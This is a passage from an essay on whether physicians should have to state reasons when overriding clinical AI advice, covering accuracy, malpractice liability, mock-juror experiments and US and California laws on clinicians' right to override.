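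Asking physicians for reasons only when the advice changes their minds would be less work. Xu and colleagues suggest something similar for people prone to deference: the system could call for a second human opinion when the AI significantly alters their first assessment. This reverses the usual requirement, because physicians would have to explain why they abandoned their own plan for the system's advice. It could reduce wrong acceptances, but it would not stop a physician from stubbornly rejecting good advice. Physicians might also have to give reasons often, since those in the intensive care simulation changed their doses in 46% of cases after seeing the recommendation.

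Such a rule could not rely on physicians to report that the AI had changed their minds. In the study by Ryan and colleagues, of the physicians who had decided against treatment and then saw the AI recommend it, 67% switched, but only about 27% said they would have decided differently without the AI. Physicians may not have noticed the AI's influence, or may not have wanted to admit it. The software would have to record each physician's first judgement and compare it with the final one.

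### Limiting the requirement to reliable advice

The formula most directly supports requiring reasons only where the advice is accurate and a wrong override would be dangerous. Physicians would also have to write fewer reasons. However, a system's average accuracy can hide poor performance for some patients.

Suppose a system is right 95% of the time for 800 familiar patients and 30% of the time for 200 unusual ones. Its overall accuracy is 82%, above the 65% break-even point. With the same changes in override rates as before, requiring physicians to give reasons for every override would prevent about 39 unsafe decisions. Requiring reasons only for familiar patients would prevent about 55, because physicians could still freely reject the system's poor advice about unusual ones.

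Xu and colleagues found this kind of pattern in their photographs, where the AI tended to do better than people when signs of disease were subtle, and people did better when symptoms were atypical or the image contained something unexpected. A physician is also most likely to know something the model does not when the patient is unusual, like the man whose pneumonia justifies a dangerous drug combination.

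Software can identify some of these patients. *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) describes COMPOSER, which checks whether a patient resembles the cases it learned from. If not, it labels the patient "indeterminate" and makes no prediction. A hospital could use a similar check to decide when physicians must give reasons. For unfamiliar patients, it would still show the advice but let physicians reject it without giving reasons. The check would miss patients who differ only in ways that nobody has recorded.

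Accuracy also depends on when someone measures it. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that Epic's model identified high-risk patients in 87% of cases, but in only 53% when researchers used data from before clinicians ordered a blood culture. The model had largely been detecting clinicians' own suspicions. A hospital that relied on the 87% figure might require physicians to give reasons for overriding advice that was much less reliable when they needed it.

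Requiring reasons for overruling the system can distort later measurements of its accuracy. If a hospital counts a warning as correct whenever a clinician confirms it, and clinicians start confirming doubtful warnings to avoid giving a reason, the system's accuracy will appear to rise. The hospital might then extend the requirement to more of the system's advice. To avoid this, the hospital would need to judge accuracy independently of the clinicians' responses, for example by having physicians who have not seen the warnings review a sample of charts.

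## Liability and legal rules on overriding

If a patient is harmed after a clinician overrides AI advice, the clinician's stated reason may become evidence in a malpractice case. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, explain that patients in the United States and Germany generally have to prove that the physician owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused the injury. Disputes about overrides are mostly about the breach. In the United States, a lay jury usually decides whether the physician acted as a reasonably careful one would have, after hearing experts hired by each side. German courts appoint independent experts, whose opinion is often decisive.

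### What a recorded reason can prove

Suppose the man with the mechanical valve and *Pneumocystis* pneumonia bleeds badly after taking the antibiotic with his warfarin. The physician had typed "*Pneumocystis* pneumonia, warfarin reduced, daily clotting tests". Her entry shows that she knew about the interaction, had a medical reason to accept the risk and planned to limit it. She also wrote it before anyone knew the outcome, which makes it more believable than an explanation she gives two years later.

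The same entry would hurt her if nobody had done the clotting tests, because it would prove she knew he needed them. If she had typed "other", the record would show that she rejected the warning but not that she had thought about it. The antibiotic alert's default sentence, that she gave no justification, would look worse.

A physician who can override an alert without giving a reason may still face legal risk, since the software may log that the alert appeared and that she closed it. The log would show that she received the warning but not why she rejected it. Requiring a reason therefore adds to her legal risk mainly when her entry is false, careless or too short to explain her thinking. Many entries are as short as those in the Chicago pilots. In a lawsuit, though, the experts would also have the patient's chart, which should help a physician whose care was better than her note.

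*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, states that clinicians may be liable for misdiagnosis if they follow an incorrect AI recommendation, and for disregarding available information if they reject a correct one. The review cites an opinion article by Sokol, who reports that the body handling negligence claims for the National Health Service in England has received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor. Sokol advises clinicians to record why they accepted or rejected a recommendation, and to have better grounds than the fact that the system produced it. This is professional advice, and nobody has shown that following it wins cases. Because it covers acceptances as well as overrides, a clinician who followed it would also have a record of her reasons for trusting advice that turned out to be wrong.

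### What clinicians fear

Mansi and Riedl (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems*, interviewed ten physicians about an imaginary AI system that recommended drug treatment. The questions were about mistakes and confidence, and did not mention the law. One physician still worried that if the record showed a rejected recommendation, someone in a lawsuit might ask which guidelines the rejection was based on and how well the physician knew them. "I'm a little concerned about how this data would be used," the physician said. But another physician felt much safer prescribing a drug after documenting a conversation with the patient's specialist.

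In *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, psychiatrists and other physicians were also wary of the legal risk of departing from an AI recommendation, for example when a tool flags a patient as a suicide risk but the physician disagrees after talking to the patient. One asked, "how do we defend that in court if something goes wrong?"

Some members of the public expect this fear to change what physicians do. In *Artificial Intelligence in Prehospital Tele-Emergency Medicine*, Durdova, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) surveyed 497 German adults about AI support for emergency physicians who advise ambulance crews remotely. In written answers, some respondents feared that physicians might have to justify departing from the AI, and might follow it to protect themselves legally. The paper does not report how many held this view, and the respondents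 were guessing about other people's behaviour.

Most of the physicians Mansi and Riedl interviewed said they would disregard the AI completely if it disagreed with them, because the disagreement might expose them to more liability. One thought there would be "no harm no foul" in rejecting a set of horrible options. Mansi and Riedl also cite research showing that physicians often misjudge their legal risk, and experiments with potential jurors suggest that this physician underestimated it.

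### How potential jurors judge an override

*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) reports the first of these experiments, run in March 2020. US adults read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose hospital routinely used an AI system to recommend chemotherapy doses. The system recommended either the standard dose of 900 mg every three weeks or an unusual dose of 4,500 mg. The physician either accepted the recommendation or gave the other dose, and the patient was harmed in every case. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision. About a third of the 2,060 people who finished failed comprehension checks, but the results held with them included.

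Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. The German physicians stood in for court-appointed experts. The table gives the average ratings from both studies, with higher numbers meaning a more reasonable decision:

| | AI advised the standard dose: accepted | AI advised the standard dose: overruled | AI advised the unusual dose: accepted | AI advised the unusual dose: overruled |
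|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults, 2020 | 5.77 | 3.87 | 5.09 | 4.55 |
| US adults, 2023 | 5.45 | 4.74 | 5.16 | 5.03 |
| German adults | 5.24 | 4.73 | 4.80 | 4.94 |
| German physicians | 6.03 | 5.31 | 6.07 | 5.79 |

(The article prints the German physicians' third rating as 60.07, an obvious slip for 6.07.)

Every group rated a physician as less reasonable for overruling AI advice to give the standard dose than for accepting it. But overruling that advice also meant giving an unusual dose, so the gap combines two possible faults. Comparing physicians who gave the same dose separates them. Among US adults in 2020, a physician who gave the standard dose received a reasonableness rating of 5.77 if the AI had recommended it and 4.55 if she had overruled the AI to give it, a difference of 1.22 points. The difference was the same for the unusual dose (5.09 − 3.87). Departing from standard care lowered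 the rating by less, 0.68 points, whether or not the AI had advised it.

By 2023 the penalty for overruling the AI had fallen to 0.42 points among US adults, again for both doses. Tacconelli and colleagues call their result a replication. The pattern was the same, but the penalty was only about a third as large as in the earlier study. It could have shrunk because people had become more used to AI and its mistakes, or because the two studies recruited and excluded participants differently.

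When the AI recommended the unusual dose, US adults in 2023 rated accepting and overruling about equally. A physician who rejects unorthodox advice to give standard care therefore seems to risk little. The case of the man with pneumonia is similar, since the antibiotic that triggers the warning is the standard treatment for his infection. His physician would do well to name the infection in her reason, although neither experiment tested whether that would help her.

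Only one of the 16 averages in the table is below 4, the scale's midpoint, so participants did not generally regard an override as unreasonable. They rated reasonableness but did not reach verdicts, hear rival experts or deliberate with other jurors, and both studies used the same cancer case.

The design also left out correct overrides. Tobia and colleagues point out that the physicians who overruled the AI had rejected advice that was right for the patient, while those who accepted it had followed wrong advice. The experiments therefore show that people judged wrong overrides more harshly than wrong acceptances, but not how they would judge a physician who was right to overrule the AI and whose patient did badly anyway.

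Experiments in radiology found a similar penalty. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a study of more than 1,300 people, who viewed radiologists as more culpable for missing an abnormality if AI had found it. Michael Bernstein, who led the study, said missing an abnormality that AI had found could be worse for a radiologist than missing it with no AI involved. According to Penn State, mock jurors were less inclined to hold the radiologist liable if they learned the AI's error rates. Good hospital records of how often the system is wrong could therefore help physicians who override unreliable advice defend themselves before a jury.

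A 2026 experiment by Bernstein's team comes closest to testing whether evidence of careful thought protects a physician. Nearly 75% of mock jurors thought a radiologist who read a scan once had failed in the duty of care, compared with 53% when the radiologist read it twice, according to Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*. The second reading may have convinced jurors that the radiologist had exercised independent judgement, but the study did not examine their reasons. A good written reason might have a similar effect, though a few typed words are weaker evidence of care than a second look at the scan. AJMC (2026) adds that nobody knows whether a second reading would help a radiologist when the AI has missed the abnormality too.

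Patients also react to disagreement between a clinician and an AI, and their reaction depends on which of them recommends more testing. *Patient Reactions to Artificial Intelligence–Clinician Discrepancies* (Madanay, 2025) reports an experiment in which 1,606 US adults imagined having a scan for lung cancer. Some read that the AI recommended further imaging at once but the radiologist advised another scan in six months. Their agreement with the radiologist averaged 4.01 out of 6, compared with 4.57 among people whose radiologist gave the same advice without any AI. In the first group, 48% would have followed the advice to wait, compared with 63% in the second. When the radiologist recommended more testing than the AI, agreement was 4.63, so participants did not penalize the radiologist for disagreeing. The experiment measured confidence and satisfaction, and an unhappy patient does not necessarily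 sue, but it suggests that clinicians have more explaining to do when they override a system to do less.

None of the three experiments on cancer treatment and screening varied whether the physician had given a reason. The reported radiology comparisons concern the AI's finding, its error rates and the number of readings. So there is no direct evidence on whether a stated reason reduces blame, or whether a poor reason is worse than none. Researchers could test both questions by adding one line to the chemotherapy story. Some participants would read a specific reason, others a vague one, and others that the physician had left the box empty.

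### Fear of blame and how hospitals can reduce it

Grayson Baird, one of Bernstein's co-authors, told Radiology Business that disagreeing with AI is becoming too risky for radiologists: "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you". Requiring a stated reason could strengthen the incentive to accept the AI's advice. A physician already expects to be blamed more if she overrules the system and is wrong, and now she must also write a sentence that a lawyer might quote. If she is 70% sure that the advice is wrong, she may still decide that overruling it isn't worth the risk, and her patient then gets the treatment she thought was probably worse.

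*Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* reports the argument that once an AI tool is part of the standard of care, physicians may face liability for ignoring it and may defer to it against their own judgement. Tobia and colleagues also expect the legal incentive to accept AI advice to strengthen as AI use becomes normal, although the smaller penalty in 2023 does not fit that prediction so far.

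A hospital can reduce the fear by keeping the use of reasons for learning separate from discipline. The team that repairs the alerts needs to know which rule fired, what the clinician wrote and what the chart contained, but seldom who the clinician was. The hospital could remove clinicians' names before that team sees the entries, and could promise not to start disciplinary proceedings merely for overriding the system or giving a clumsy reason. If a patient was harmed, a separate review would examine the care as a whole.

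A team that never sees names cannot spot a physician who repeatedly overrides sound warnings. While a patient is still in danger, someone such as the pharmacist calling about a warfarin dose also needs to know who wrote the entry. A hospital could show the name to the people treating the patient but remove it from the monthly analysis. The trials of reason requirements did not test this arrangement, so its effect on what clinicians write or decide is unknown.

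The hospital also can't promise that a reason will stay out of court, particularly one in the patient's record, but it can be honest about that. Mansi and Riedl recommend telling physicians how their documentation and audit requests might be used in a legal case, even if the answer is that nobody knows yet. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025), a paper on designing AI support for treating injured children, also calls for clear policies on clinicians' responsibility and liability. Legal reassurance would not remove every objection. The same paper cites a study in which ophthalmologists disliked being asked to justify certain decisions simply because it added steps to their work.

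### US proposals and laws on overriding

A law can protect clinicians' power to override AI advice without exempting them from explaining why. The *Right to Override Act*, a bill that Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal introduced in the U.S. Senate in October 2025, would require employers to let health professionals override a system's output "in a timely manner" whenever they judge this appropriate for the patient. The bill covers software based on clinical guidelines as well as models trained on data, so it would apply to many fixed-rule alerts. It neither requires clinicians to state a reason nor forbids employers to ask for one.

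Requiring professionals to record their reasons would probably be lawful under the bill if entering them took a few seconds. A long form that delayed an urgent drug might not allow a timely override. The bill would also forbid employers from punishing a professional for a proper override, including through a bad performance review or a retaliatory investigation. But it protects only the act of overriding, so a hospital might still be able to discipline someone who refused to record a reason.

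The bill may restrict who can review a professional's stated reasons. It would require employers to prohibit the sharing of "override data" about an identifiable professional, which it defines as any data related to following or departing from a system's output. A stated reason seems to fit that definition. But the bill does not define "sharing", so it's unclear whether a pharmacist could read a named physician's reasons the next morning, or whether colleagues could see them in the patient's record. The prohibition has an exception for malpractice and negligence cases, so a physician's reasons could be used against her in court even if her hospital never circulated them.

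Requiring someone else to approve a professional's reasons for overriding is the hardest rule to reconcile with the bill. The bill makes the professional's own judgement the test of whether she may override, and an approver who could refuse would replace her judgement with their own. Markey raised this problem when he introduced the bill, speaking of nurses who cannot override decision software without a supervisor's permission, MeriTalk reports. The union National Nurses United supports the bill, according to Capitol Releases. A hospital could argue that a pharmacist who refuses a dangerous drug pair is also exercising the professional judgement that the bill protects. It would have more trouble defending a rule that made a nurse ask a manager who had never seen the patient.

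California has gone further with AB 1979, a law that takes effect on 1 January 2027. Hospitals, clinics and physicians' offices must take reasonable steps to preserve clinicians' ability to use independent professional judgement when AI informs a patient's care, as Sheppard's *California Enacts New Safeguards For Clinical AI And Health Care Chatbot Privacy* (2026) explains. The law applies to AI systems, so a simple drug-interaction rule may fall outside it. Asking a clinician to enter her reasons for an override leaves her judgement intact and seems compatible with this duty. A block that she could not lift, or could lift only with a manager's consent, would be harder to reconcile with it, but nobody has yet tested the law on either point.

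A second California bill, AB 2575, would have protected clinicians more directly. The California Assembly Committee on Health's *AB 2575* (2026) describes an early version, which would have banned retaliation against workers who overrode a system or followed one their employer had approved. It would also have stopped developers and hospitals from arguing that they were not liable because a clinician had failed to override the AI. That argument adds to the risk clinicians already face when they override advice, since it makes them answerable for bad advice they accept. Defendants could still have presented evidence that the clinician shared the fault.

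Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed AB 2575 in September 2026. Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026) reports that he considered the bill's standard of proof impractical and objected that the state's labor commissioner, who would have heard complaints, lacks the medical expertise to judge standards of care. The second objection applies equally to hospitals that review or approve reasons for overrides, because a manager without clinical training cannot tell a good reason from a bad one.

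Newsom signed SB 947, which governs how employers use software to assess their staff and takes effect in July 2027. Under this law, employers cannot discipline or dismiss an employee based on software output alone. If a California hospital used a program to score clinicians' reasons for overriding AI advice, a person would have to find other evidence, such as a supervisor's review or the clinician's work, before the hospital could act on a low score.
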